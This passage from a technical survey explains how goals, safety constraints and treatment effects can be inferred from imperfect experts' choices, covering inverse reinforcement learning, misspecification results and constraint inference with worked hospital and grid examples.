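Other researchers try to work around the hidden factor. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use a diagram of what affects what to test whether imitation is possible. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) looks for recorded variables that are enough to reproduce the expert's decisions. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, use an *instrument*, something that changes the expert's action but is unrelated to the hidden factor and affects the result only through that action. If patients arrived at random and night doctors gave the drug more readily than day doctors, the shift could serve as an instrument. These methods are mainly meant to recover a good policy, so they do not by themselves show what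 an untried treatment does.

### Signs that an assumption has failed

The clearest sign that the expert is mistaken or the record is incomplete is an empty feasible set. Suppose clinicians always give a₁, worth 6.3, and a trial then shows that a₂ works 90 per cent of the time, making it worth 8.1. No model fits both the trial and the choices unless ε is at least 1.8. The clinicians gave up that much by the analyst's standard, but the figure does not show whether they were mistaken, wanted something else or had sicker patients than those in the trial.

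*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) presents a test that can detect an expert's false beliefs even when the expert knows things the record omits. New York judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting who will fail to appear in court. If a judge releases everyone whose risk, given all that the judge knows, is below some threshold, then within any group the average risk is below the threshold for those released and above it for those detained. Suppose released defendants with one kind of criminal record miss court 40 per cent of the time, while at most 30 per cent of detained defendants with another kind would have done so. The threshold would have to be above 40 per cent to fit the first figure and below 30 per cent to fit the second, so no single threshold fits both.

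The courts assign judges to cases almost at random, so other judges' decisions help to bound what detained defendants would have done if released. Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges reacted too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The test assumes that some characteristics, such as past failures to appear, affect a judge's estimate of the risk but not how much the judge minds it.

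He also proves that without such an assumption, or if the missing outcomes can take any value, accurate beliefs can explain any pattern of choices. This is why a nonempty feasible set proves so little. The ward's analyst can always explain a refusal of a₂ by supposing a₂ is useless, and nothing in the record can rule this out.

Even a narrow set can be wrong. In the earlier example, a colleague always gives a₂ and makes choices within 1.8 of the best, which puts p₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. If the analyst wrongly assumes a margin of 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.7. This range looks precise, but it excludes the true value if p₂ is 0.5. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) warns that false assumptions can make an estimated set too small before they make it empty, and *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) adds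 that readers may wrongly attribute the narrowness to informative data.

In the Utah sentencing data, different assumptions about judges can lead to opposite conclusions about treatment. Tabarrok reports that Manski and Nagin also assume that offenders in different court districts respond alike to treatment, even though the districts sentence differently. Each district then gives its own range for the same effect, and the truth must lie where the ranges overlap. For offenders with two or more earlier referrals, residential treatment raises reoffending by between 2 and 6 percentage points if judges are competent, but lowers it by between 11 and 62 points if judges send the riskiest offenders there. These two results do not overlap, but neither range is empty, so the data cannot settle which assumption about the judges is right. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves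 that researchers can reach similarly conflicting conclusions even from the same false model, if they use different subsets of its implications.

A conflict between the constraints and the counts is easier to detect. With ten patients per treatment, moving a success rate by 0.1 is less than one standard error, so luck is a reasonable explanation. With 1,000 patients on each option in the drug example, moving the two survival rates by 0.15 shifts them by about 10 and 16 standard errors, which luck cannot explain. Large adjustments to rates based on many observations are a better sign of conflict than the number of violated constraints, because a constraint can be violated simply because a treatment has no recorded outcomes.

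Held-out data, which the analyst did not use for fitting, can reveal the same conflict. The fitted model predicts that 75 per cent of treated patients will survive, but only 60 per cent of those in the held-out records do. A model that repeats the recorded rates of 60 and 90 per cent would pass this test and still be wrong about what the drug does, because records from the same clinicians reflect the same hidden differences and false beliefs.

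### What the remedies cost

If no model satisfies all the inequalities, relaxing them far enough will always admit one. *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018) describes a way to tell why the relaxation was needed. If the amount needed shrinks fast enough as the sample grows, the cause was sampling error. Otherwise the assumptions are wrong, and the answer describes only the relaxed model.

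A larger tolerance weakens the bounds, but in inverse transition learning the same ε also sets the required gap, so raising it to remove one false constraint makes another stricter. To accept the recorded rates in the drug example, ε must be at least 0.4. Any treatment that clinicians never used must then be worth at least 0.4 less than the drug's recorded 0.5, or at most 0.1. Separate values for the tolerance and the gap would avoid this, but would add one more number to justify.

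Adding experts helps when their mistakes differ. If one hospital always gives a₁ and 70 per cent of its patients recover, while a second always gives a₂ and 80 per cent recover, then either one hospital is choosing badly or their patients differ. The analyst would not have noticed this from one hospital's data. But cardiologists who follow the same guideline share its errors, so adding more of them provides little new evidence. If the analyst keeps only the models consistent with every expert's choices, one mistaken expert can also rule out the true model, and Rambachan's figure for judges suggests that a large group will usually include several mistaken experts.

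Richer records deal with hidden information directly, but they make coverage worse. Once the record includes severity, all the severe patients have the drug and none of the mild ones do. This removes the false comparison, along with any apparent evidence about how either group would do under the other option. The remaining inequality is that at most 50 per cent of severe patients would survive without the drug. This is true and useful, but it still allows any rate from 0 to 50 per cent, and mild patients' survival rate with the drug could be anything.

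Soft constraints protect against occasional slips but, as with the thousand identical choices of a₁, they can make choices dictated by a protocol look like evidence of a large difference in value. Adjusting β does not help if two treatments are equally good, because a Boltzmann-rational clinician then picks each half the time, whatever β is. The probability that such a clinician prescribes a particular one of them twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

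## Inverse reinforcement learning: the same inequality with the goal unknown

Most of the ward examples so far took the clinician's goal as known and tried to work out what a₂ does. Inverse reinforcement learning swaps the two. Suppose a trial at another hospital finds that a₂ stabilises 40 per cent of patients, so p₂ = 0.4, while p₁ is still 0.7. The analyst now knows what both treatments do but not what the clinician cares about. Let a stable morning be worth R, and let a₁ have an immediate cost c, perhaps because it requires a painful injection. With a discount factor of 0.9, a₁ is worth 0.63R − c and a₂ is worth 0.36R. If an optimal clinician gives a₁, then

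c ≤ 0.27R

If R is 10, the cost is at most 2.7. A different kind of patient can provide a lower bound on the cost. Suppose a₁ works only half the time in older patients, a₂ still works 40 per cent of the time, and the clinician gives them a₂. Then 0.36R is at least 0.45R − c, so c is at least 0.09R. Observing choices under different dynamics therefore narrows the range of possible rewards, much as varying the rewards narrowed the range for p₂ earlier.

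### Why rewards are easier to bound than dynamics

The inequality is linear in R and c because the known dynamics determine all the multipliers. It stays linear over many steps. When the clinician could repeat a₁ every morning until the patient was stable, the value of doing so was a fraction with the unknown p₁ in both the numerator and the denominator. If the analyst knows that p₁ is 0.7 and a₁ costs nothing, that value is 0.863R.

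In general, the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend only on the dynamics and the discount factor. Comparing the expert's policy with one alternative therefore gives one linear inequality in the rewards. Together, these inequalities leave a convex cone, so multiplying any reward function in the set by a positive number gives another in the set. Fixing the scale, for instance by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, turns the cone into the polytope mentioned earlier. The set for the two-stage version of a₂ was not convex only because x and y were both unknown. When they are known, a₂ is worth 0.81xyR, which is linear in R, so the set is convex.

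Adding a tolerance for mistakes changes the inequality to c ≤ 0.27R + ε. The set is still convex but is no longer a cone, because ε does not scale with c and R. A tolerance of 0.5 is strict if R is 100 and generous if R is 1, so the analyst has to choose a scale before ε is meaningful.

### Rewards that explain too much

In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* posed the problem in this form. They had in mind teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and finding out what a natural system is optimising. However, too many rewards satisfied their inequalities.

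A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality. The Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves this obvious solution for students to find. If nothing matters to the clinician, R and c are both 0, and a₁ is as good a choice as any other. Any reward that is equal across all states and actions also satisfies the inequalities.

*Reward shaping* is less obvious. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for each move from s to s′ as follows:

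R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the two-stage treatment, let Φ be 10 for the intermediate condition and 0 for every other state. Moving into that condition then adds 9 to the reward. Moving out subtracts 10 one step later, which is equivalent to subtracting 9 at the time of moving in. The two changes cancel whatever the clinician does, so no choice changes. But an analyst could still believe that the clinician strongly favors the intermediate condition and strongly dislikes seeing patients leave it.

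Reward can also move between outcomes of the same action. If a₁'s failures are fevers and fast pulses in equal numbers, making fevers one point better and fast pulses one point worse leaves the value of a₁ unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, this kind of redistribution and a positive scale factor. These differences are therefore harmless within one environment, but replacing the reward with zero is not, because the zero reward ranks all policies equal.

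### Picking one reward

Researchers responded by adding a rule for choosing one reward from the set. Maximum-margin methods, which go back to Ng and Russell, choose the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. In the ward, suppose R and c both lie between 0 and 10. The margin, 0.27R − c, is greatest when R is 10 and c is 0. The method therefore sets c to 0, meaning that the injection has no downside for the clinician, although the clinician's choice is compatible with any c up to 2.7.

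Maximum-entropy methods instead assume that the expert's choices are noisy, and fit a reward to how often each choice is made. If β is 1 and the clinician gives a₁ to nine patients in ten, a₁ must be better by ln 9, or about 2.2. With R = 10, the cost is then 0.5. This gets far more information from the record than the inequality alone does. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, if the noise model is correct, such frequencies determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank every policy. Perfectly optimal behaviour usually isn't enough to do this. But if the clinician always gives a₁, the best fit is again the widest gap allowed, with c = 0.

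Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over rewards. If R is 10 and all values of c from 0 to 10 are equally likely beforehand, the chance that c exceeds 2.7 is 73 per cent. Seeing a clinician with β = 1 choose a₁ once lowers it to 25 per cent. Of the three methods, this one shows most clearly what remains unknown, though the answer depends on the prior.

For some purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. The program matches the expert's average totals for the outcomes and actions that the reward depends on. If a policy stabilises 70 per cent of patients and gives as many injections as the clinician, it earns the same 0.63R − c as the clinician, whatever R and c are.

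The choice of reward matters a good deal once the reward is used for more than imitation. Lazzati and Metelli criticize most methods for planning with an arbitrary reward from the feasible set as if it were the true one, without estimating the loss if it is not. The alternative is to keep the whole set. Metelli and colleagues studied the set itself in 2021 and 2023, and worked out how much data an analyst needs to estimate it. Later researchers extended the theory to fixed records, where the analyst cannot collect new data. Poiani and colleagues' result on suboptimal experts belongs to the same theory, but it also requires an optimal expert.

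### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement that demonstrators be optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound εₖ on how far their total reward falls short of the best possible. The analyst keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's bound.

Suppose the analyst knows that R is 10. One clinician always gives a₁ and is within 0.5 of the best, so c is at most 3.2. Another always gives a₂ and is also within 0.5 of the best, so c is at least 2.2. At least one of them is making a mistake unless c is exactly 2.7, but together their choices still narrow c to between 2.2 and 3.2.

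For longer problems, Kim and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy*, dₖ(s, a), the discounted share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s. A reward r survives if there are state values V that satisfy two conditions:

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), for every state and action

(1 − γ) × Σ μ₀(s) × V(s) − Σ r(s, a) × dₖ(s, a) ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator

Here μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first condition ensures that V is at least as high as the value any policy could achieve. The second limits each demonstrator's shortfall from V to the declared bound. Both are linear in r and V, so standard software can search the set. Rewards are non-negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs, so the largest possible shortfall is 1.

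Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from the surviving set, and it removes a reward exactly when the newcomer's shortfall under that reward exceeds the declared bound. The set is certain to shrink if this bound is below α/n, where α is the share of time the newcomer spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and n is the number of pairs already visited. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses a reward equal to 1/n on every previously visited pair and zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator has no shortfall under this reward, while the newcomer's shortfall is α/n. If earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends 30 per cent of the time on other pairs, any bound below 0.006 eliminates that reward.

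### What the recovery theorems promise

Kim and colleagues measure success by the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall under any surviving reward. If this shortfall is zero, the policy is optimal under every surviving reward.

Their first theorem limits the gap when some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The gap is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the mixture's occupancy and the optimal one, plus the mixture's average declared bound. If the differences sum to 0.05 and the average bound is 0.02, the optimal policy falls short by at most 0.07 under any survivor.

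The second theorem can apply even when every demonstrator is poor. A reward is wrong if the optimal policy falls short by more than δ under it. For a given wrong reward, the theorem requires a reference reward under which the optimal policy is optimal, and a demonstrator whose shortfall under that reference is within δ of the declared bound. Switching from the reference to the wrong reward must also benefit the optimal policy more than the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds the declared bound, which eliminates that reward. If these conditions hold for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ.

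Kim and colleagues describe this as sufficient coverage, but visiting every state and action isn't enough. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and each group has one right and one wrong treatment. One clinician treats only the young correctly, and another only the old. If we reverse the reward, so that every wrong treatment counts as right, each clinician is still right for half the patients. Neither clinician's shortfall changes, so no pair of bounds on the shortfalls can eliminate the reversed reward without also eliminating the true one. The theorem doesn't apply here because the reversal lowers the value of the originally optimal policy more than it lowers either clinician's.

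Intersection does have a clear advantage when some demonstrators are known to be useless. A demonstrator with a declared bound of 1 excludes nothing, so adding a hundred of them doesn't change the set. A maximum-entropy method instead fits everyone's choices together, and Kim and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive values of β, enough bad demonstrators can outweigh a nearly optimal one. They give a similar counterexample for methods that learn from rankings.

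The theorems do not rule out uninformative rewards. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it always remains in the set. To get a useful reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one in the set that maximises the difference in total reward between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy they assume is much worse, such as acting at random.

### Grid-world and language-model experiments

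The first test is a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which carries a traveller from its entrance to another square. In one version, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knows one different portal. Demonstrators ignore the portals they do not know and otherwise take the best route. Each provides 100 journeys of 40 steps. The table shows the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

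| | Feasible set: 1 demonstrator | Feasible set: 20 | Maximum entropy: 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new demonstrator knows more portals | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more impressive because none of its demonstrators is close to optimal. The problem with the young and old patients does not arise with the portals, probably because a single goal square explains all the demonstrators' behavior.

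The rule for choosing among the surviving rewards may explain much of these results. Every declared bound was 0.1, which is very loose on the scale that Kim and colleagues use. The grid has 2,000 state-action pairs, so the average reward is 0.0005, and any reward that puts no more than a tenth of its total on any one pair passes every test whatever the demonstrators do. A constant reward would also score a perfect 0 on this measure. The maximum-entropy method used β = 1 throughout, and it might have done better with a value suited to the size of the rewards.

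The second experiment uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the other four. Kim and colleagues trained the model to score answers, then counted how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method ranked 64 per cent of these pairs correctly with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward.

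The comparison with the maximum-entropy method isn't quite even, because only the feasible-set method received a baseline answer in addition to the demonstrations. In this baseline, "unknown" replaced every tool name. Subtracting it from the demonstrations cancels the parts that the demonstrators got wrong.

### When a declared bound is too small

Both recovery theorems assume that the declared bounds never exclude a target reward. Bounds that are too tight permanently eliminate one. The second theorem also needs near-violations, which don't occur if the bounds are too loose.

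Suppose the injection really costs 3.5 and R is 10. Giving a₁ is then worth 2.8 and giving a₂ is worth 3.6, so the clinician who always gives a₁ falls short by 0.8. If the analyst declares a bound of 0.5 for each clinician, as before, the inferred cost is between 2.2 and 3.2. As with p₂ earlier, a bound that is too small gives a narrow range that excludes the true value.

A reliable bound seems hard to obtain. The shortfall depends on the reward, so declaring that a clinician is within 0.5 of the best requires some knowledge of the cost that the analyst is trying to learn. An outside assessor who shares the clinician's goal might provide that knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown and suggest starting with generous values, then reducing them while watching validation performance and constraint violations. This is a sensible practical approach, but it gives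 up the guarantee, and none of their experiments tests what happens when the declared bounds are wrong.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the expert's competence cannot also be learned from behaviour without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The analyst sees only the resulting policy.

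For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy. A clinician who always gives a₁ may be rational and want patients to recover, or may want them to stay ill and always choose the action that serves this goal worst. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't separate them. This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an optimal agent under every possible dynamics would reduce Ng and Russell's ambiguity to the choice of a constant and a scale.

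Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones, and most of the paper is about why this fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any adequate pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

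- a planner that follows the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

A realistic account is probably longer, because its planner must also describe the person's biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number first changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this part of the argument is informal. The reversed account needs no such argument, because adding two minus signs to a program hardly lengthens it.

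They also consider ways to avoid this result. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently contrived language the true pair could be a single character. Their result therefore covers only languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. Counting running time as well as length does not help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three useless pairs but still allow the reversed one.

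In the replies that Skalse and Abate describe, researchers add knowledge about people instead of relying on simplicity. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that this approach faces serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) included biases from behavioural psychology in their model of the person. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Neither result contradicts the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that people judge one another's goals well enough because people share "normative assumptions", which are not learned from observation alone.

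Competence within a stated margin is an assumption of this sort. It rules out a clinician who wants patients to stay ill, because a₁ would be far from the best choice for that goal. The theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot confirm the assumption, though it gives no reason to think the assumption false.

### Wrong models of the expert

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it is useful to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022) call a model robust to an error if the learned reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one. The full-optimality model isn't robust to any error, but the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies if the expert uses every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even when the frequencies don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

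If the formula does hold, an analyst learning rewards can also assume the wrong β and still rank all policies correctly, whereas the wrong β changes the estimates of an analyst learning dynamics. Suppose the clinician gives a₁ nine times in ten. Doubling the assumed β from 1 to 2 halves the inferred advantage of a₁ from 2.2 to 1.1. If the reward is unknown, the analyst can halve both R and c, which leaves every decision the same, but if the dynamics are unknown and R is fixed at 10, with no cost, the estimate of p₂ rises from 0.46 to 0.58.

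No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards, which is 0 if the rewards rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They show that no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible, however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics.

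Shaping explains why. In the two-stage treatment, the extra reward of 9 and the later penalty of 10 cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.91, the discounted penalty is 9.1, which leaves a loss of 0.1. That loss is negligible, but shaping terms can be any size. With 9,000 and 10,000, the loss is 100, enough to outweigh the value of curing the patient.

This is a worst case over all conceivable rewards, and few people would attribute such a reward to a clinician. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards can help. For example, if only one transition has a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Their results rule out a general guarantee, but experiments by Chan and colleagues suggest that typical errors may be more manageable. An analyst who relies on the inferred reward must still justify the restriction, and the true reward must satisfy it.

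Errors in the dynamics can reverse the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which a step to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 3 for moving straight right and 0 for either diagonal, while another gives −3 for moving straight right and 3 for either diagonal. Both average 1 per attempted step to the right, so behaviour on that grid cannot distinguish them. On a grid where every step goes as intended, the first reward makes the agent go right, while the second, with the signs reversed for moves to the left, makes it go left.

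### When reward and dynamics are both unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows that the same choice can make sense under opposite goals if the beliefs differ too. Alice has a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers.

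The ward has the same problem if the analyst loses the trial result for a₂. The choice of a₁ then says only that

c ≤ 0.63R − 0.9p₂R

The product p₂R makes the set non-convex again. For example, R = 20, p₂ = 0.1, c = 10.8 satisfies the inequality, and so does R = 10, p₂ = 0.6, c = 0.9, but their average does not. A larger difficulty is that very different explanations fit equally well. Keep R at 10 and compare two of them:

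| | Success rate of a₂ | Cost of a₁ | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | Best treatment if a₁ had no cost or side benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ works badly | 0.4 | 2 | 4.3 | 3.6 | a₁ |
| The clinician likes a₁ for another reason | 0.9 | −2.5 (a benefit) | 8.8 | 8.1 | a₂ |

Under both explanations a₁ is better by 0.7, so even a noisy clinician would choose it equally often under each. But the explanations differ on which treatment stabilises more patients, which is presumably what the hospital wants to know. Joint learning needs outside information to choose between them. For example, Benac and colleagues gave their joint method a prior that already located the goal.

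Offering the clinician a known bonus for a₂ would reveal p₂ if the reward were known, but here it would not distinguish the two explanations, because under either one the clinician switches when the bonus passes 0.7. Changing how much the goal matters does distinguish them. Suppose a stable morning matters twice as much for some patients, so that R is 20, while the cost or benefit of a₁ stays the same. If a₂ works badly, a₁ is now worth 10.6 and a₂ 7.2, so an optimal clinician still gives a₁. If a₂ works 90 per cent of the time, a₁ is worth 15.1 and a₂ 16.2, so the clinician switches to a₂.

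## Inferring safety limits from what experts avoid

A clinician may also avoid a₂ because the hospital forbids it. Suppose the analyst knows everything except whether there is such a rule. A stable morning is worth 10, neither treatment has a cost, and the success rates are 70 per cent for a₁ and 90 per cent for a₂. Giving a₂ is then worth 8.1 and giving a₁ only 6.3, yet the clinician always gives a₁. An optimal clinician who was free to choose would give a₂, so a₂ must be forbidden. If a₂ worked only 40 per cent of the time, the clinician would avoid it with or without a rule, and the analyst could not tell whether the hospital forbids it.

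A hidden penalty of 2 for a₂ would explain the refusal just as well as a safety limit. As before, doubling the value of a stable morning would separate the two explanations, because the clinician would then switch to a₂ only if the penalty were the reason for the refusal. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming they know the expert's reward. They call the task of inferring the safety limit, or "constraint", *inverse constraint learning*.

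### The cheaper route not taken

Much of this work concerns robots, whose successive actions form long routes. If a competent expert does not take a route that scores better on the task's objective function, some part of that route must be off limits. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this argument into an algorithm. Chou and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the dynamics, the objective function, and the start and goal of each task.

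For example, a hospital porter pushes a trolley across a ward divided into a grid, moving one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the bottom-left cell is a wall.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A | B | C |
| Middle | start | D | E |
| Bottom | wall | F | goal |

The porter goes through A, B, C and E, which takes five steps. Two routes would take only three steps, one through D and E and the other through D and F. Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is off limits and 0 if it is safe. The algorithm looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

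Σ O(z) = 0, over the cells of each demonstrated route

Σ O(z) ≥ 1, over the cells of each cheaper route

This is an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. The porter's own route proves that A, B, C and E are safe, which leaves four of the 64 possible combinations of forbidden cells. The better route through D and E must contain a forbidden cell, and E is safe, so D is forbidden. That also explains why the porter did not take the better route through D and F, so F could be safe or forbidden. Two combinations remain, D alone or both D and F.

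Listing every surviving combination would take too long in a larger problem. Chou and colleagues instead take each unvisited cell in turn, assume that it is safe and check whether the program still has a solution. If D is assumed safe, the route through D and E has no forbidden cell, so the program has no solution and D must be off limits. If F is assumed safe, the program still has a solution, so the test does not show that F is off limits.

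The proof works only if the porter is competent. If the porter's routes can be up to two-thirds longer than the best one, the porter may take five steps even where a three-step route is allowed, so the choice doesn't show that the shorter routes are forbidden.

### What cheaper routes can prove

This small ward has few routes, but a car or a robot arm has infinitely many. Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called *hit-and-run*. The program starts from a trajectory that scores better than the expert's on the task objective. It then changes the trajectory in a random direction, by a random amount that keeps it physically possible and better than the expert's, and repeats.

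A long route that is more efficient than the expert's is weak evidence of which state is forbidden, since it could be any state on the route. The program therefore keeps most of the demonstrated route fixed and varies a short stretch. If the new route is more efficient and differs from the demonstration in only one state, that state must be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues measured how much the lower-cost routes add on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. About 34 million forbidden sets are possible before any demonstrations, and the table shows how many remain.

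| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the cells that the expert visited | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further task could separate the last three sets. A wider ward shows how this can happen. It has a fourth column on the right, with cells H, I and J from top to bottom, and the porter goes round through A, B, C, H, I and J in seven steps. A route through A, B, C and E would have taken only five, and E is its only unvisited cell, so E is off limits. The routes through D and F show that at least one of those two cells is also off limits, but not which. An errand between safe cells could prove D forbidden only if going through D alone saved a step, and it never does. For example, the route from the start to B through D is no shorter than the one through A.

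For a related reason, the algorithm cannot prove that the interior of a forbidden area is off limits. To prove that a state is off limits, the analyst needs a lower-cost route on which every other state is safe, so the state must lie within one step of safe ground. If a robot moves at most half a metre per step, the algorithm can prove nothing about states more than half a metre inside the area. Some states closer to the edge may also remain unresolved. When the expert minimizes only distance, states behind a long straight edge are hard to test, because no shorter path enters the area at just one of them.

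Dividing continuous movement into cells can also produce false proofs that a safe cell is forbidden. A sampled route may cut through the forbidden area between two of its recorded points, and the program then attributes the violation to a safe cell elsewhere on the route. In a test with a simulated car, the algorithm marked some safe ground beside the obstacle as off limits. Chou and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the edges of the cells match the edges of the forbidden area and every cell on a route contains a recorded point. The first condition is hard to guarantee when the area is unknown.

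Much less data is needed when the same limit applies in many places. In another test, a robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip on any slope of 0.05 or steeper. Chou and colleagues divided the possible slopes into narrow bands, instead of the map into cells, and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. This works only if the analyst already knows that slope determines whether the ground is safe.

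### Trusting only what experts have done

If the analyst does not know the expert's reward, they cannot tell whether a route the expert avoided was better than the one taken, so they cannot infer that it was unsafe. The porter may avoid D because of a rule or because the route past A is pleasant. The analyst can still trust that the places the porter went are safe.

Lindner and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with a method called CoCoRL. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, it learns a convex set of safe behaviour from demonstrations with unknown rewards. For example, suppose a hospital sets limits on weighted sums of the average doses of two drugs. One ward averages 2 units of the first drug and 6 of the second, another averages 6 and 2, and both comply. Treating half of all patients each way gives an average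 of 4 units of each drug, which must also comply.

An average of 5 and 5 may be safe, but the analyst does not allow it because mixing the two wards' practices cannot produce it. The same goes for 1 and 1, since the unknown rule might set a minimum dose. In the porter's ward, a similarly cautious analyst uses only A, B, C and E, avoiding F as well as D. This gives up useful options, but it requires only that the experts were safe, not efficient. A porter who wanders carefully is more helpful than one who always takes the shortest permitted route, because the wanderer shows that more cells are safe.

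Caution is harder to maintain when a program has to learn a whole skill. In that 2026 paper, Papadopoulos and Vouros gave their own program 40 human demonstrations of each of four simulated driving and navigation tasks. The program estimates how closely each new state resembles the demonstrated ones, penalises unfamiliar states, and discourages action values there from exceeding the value at the most similar demonstrated state. Its safety cost was between 30 and 92 per cent lower than that of a program with no safety limits, but the human demonstrators had a cost of zero on every task. On the two hardest tasks, the program also earned slightly negative rewards, while the humans averaged 14.1 and 7.5.

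### The most probable limit

Scobee and Sastry proposed a probabilistic version in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They assume the expert chooses among whole permitted routes by the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1. Forbidding a cell removes every route that uses it, so the remaining routes become more probable. The analyst looks for the forbidden cells that make the demonstrations most probable.

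This calculation for the original ward includes only the porter's five-step route and the two three-step routes, with a reward of −1 per step. If every cell is permitted, a noisy porter takes the five-step route about 6 per cent of the time. Forbidding F raises this to 12 per cent, and forbidding D raises it to 100 per cent, so the analyst adds D to the forbidden set. Forbidding F as well would not raise the probability, so F stays permitted, although the record contains no evidence that it is safe.

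The method can also forbid states that are actually safe. Forbidding a state that nobody visited never makes the demonstrations less probable, and usually makes them at least slightly more probable. The method therefore needs to stop adding states when the improvement falls below a threshold, and the analyst's choice of threshold affects which states it forbids.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to experts who want different things. This should help, because a place that experts with different tastes all avoid is more likely to be off limits than a place that one expert avoids, which that expert may simply dislike. Two simulated experts crossed a grid to the same goal. One preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter water. The program received ten routes from each, mixed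 together without labels. It repeatedly guessed which type of expert produced each route, estimated what each type liked, and added forbidden cells.

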